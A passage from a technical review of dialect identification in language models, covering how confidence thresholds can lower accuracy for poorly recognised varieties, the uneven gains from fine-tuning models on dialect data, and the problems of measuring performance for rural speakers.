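A classifier can also return no label when its confidence falls below a threshold, τ. Computer scientists call this selective classification. It does not make a variety easier to recognize, but it can prevent some wrong labels. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain why it may help the wrong people. They give each sample a margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Then

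share answered = P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)

accuracy of the answers = P(margin ≥ τ) / share answered

Suppose 900 samples come from variety A, which the classifier gets right 90 percent of the time, and 100 from variety C, which it gets right 40 percent of the time. If the margins in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 has these effects:

| Variety | Accuracy with no threshold | Share answered with the threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
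|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| All | 85% | 59% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises by 9 points, but two-thirds of the C samples get no label and the remaining labels are less accurate than before. Raising the threshold removes the uncertain answers, and in group C the confident answers are more often wrong than right. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy in groups that start above 50 percent and lowers it in those that start below. Dunn and Wong's classifier averaged 36 percent across New Zealand cities, so a threshold could well reduce its accuracy there.

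Jones and colleagues found such effects in five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, none of them about dialect. On photographs sorted by hair color, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, but the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 percent.

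Worst-group training largely solved this. After it, a stricter threshold improved accuracy for the worst group at nearly the same rate as for the others, though small gaps remained in two of the collections. The method requires knowing each training sample's group. That is easy when the groups are countries, since the labels already record them, but a developer who wants to protect rural speakers must first find out which samples come from them.

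### Further training on dialect conversations

Extra training on Oh and colleagues' generated conversations raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on real language by 19.4 points, but the gains were uneven.

| Variety | Before, nine options | After, nine options | Before, six options | After, six options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 62.5% | 76.6% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Philippine | 57.3% | 70.6% | 55.9% | 76.1% |
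| Indian | 44.1% | 89.7% | 51.1% | 96.9% |
| Irish | 31.2% | 29.2% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Nigerian | 27.3% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 58.2% |
| Australian | 11.2% | 28.2% | 12.7% | 46.5% |

With nine options, the model became more accurate, but the gap between the best and worst varieties grew from 51 to 62 points. With only the six varieties present in the test as options, the gap shrank from 72 to 50 points.

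The three extra options were British, Canadian and Scottish English, and they account for much of the difference. The trained model labeled 59 percent of the Irish samples Scottish and 49 percent of the Australian samples British. Many of these answers may be defensible. For example, people in both Ireland and Scotland say "wee". When Oh and colleagues removed the samples in which this was the only Irish marker, accuracy on Irish English was 33.2 percent before training and 58.7 percent after it. The trained model's mistakes were also more sensible, since it chose a historically related variety in 64 percent of them, compared with 13 percent before training.

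The training task matters too. Training the model to choose replies in the user's dialect also improved its dialect identification, but training it only on identification made it worse at choosing replies, by 10.6 points on average.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, asked whether a model that handles dialect input better will also write in dialect. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma further on 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and territories, then on answering general requests. On a test that separates British, American and unmarked English, Llama's score rose from 38.9 to 59.3 percent and Qwen's from 56.4 to 64.9, but Gemma's fell from 59.4 to 26.4. All three did worse on GLUE, a set of general language tests.

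Better scores did not lead the models to answer in dialect. Recognizable dialect appeared only after Painter and colleagues trained them on sample answers rewritten in one target variety. Human raters then compared Llama's answers from before and after this training. Excluding ties, they judged the later version more dialectal in 84 percent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English, but only 48 percent for Australian English. Each figure is based on 50 judgments by two people. Also rewarding the model for using more dialect grammar did not make its answers more convincing to raters.

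### Tests inside countries and on rural speakers

Most of these results concern whole countries or languages, though Kim and colleagues scored England and Scotland separately, and Painter and colleagues had raters judge Northern British English. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) tries two remedies on a classifier that separates AAVE tweets from others in the United States. One removes non-AAVE tweets until the two groups are equal in size, and the other weights the loss according to each group's share of the data. But AAVE is a social variety, so these remedies give little evidence about differences between places. Of the experiments discussed here, only Johnson and colleagues' measured results for rural speakers, and it tested geolocation.

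Dunn and Wong's data could support a direct test, because each sample is already labeled with one of 1,120 places. Worst-group training would be difficult with that many groups, however, and Bartelds and colleagues tried at most 18. A small town's loss is noisy, so the place with the highest loss would often be there by chance, and training would keep shifting weight toward such places. Visitors' tweets would make this worse. If many tweets from a small New Zealand town come from Australians, the loss on those tweets will stay high, and the extra weight would train the model to label Australian English as New Zealand English.

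Grouping places by population density within each country would give steadier estimates, but it would put Northland and Southland in one group although their speech differs, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. A developer would still need to check accuracy in each region separately, using writers whose text was not in the training data.
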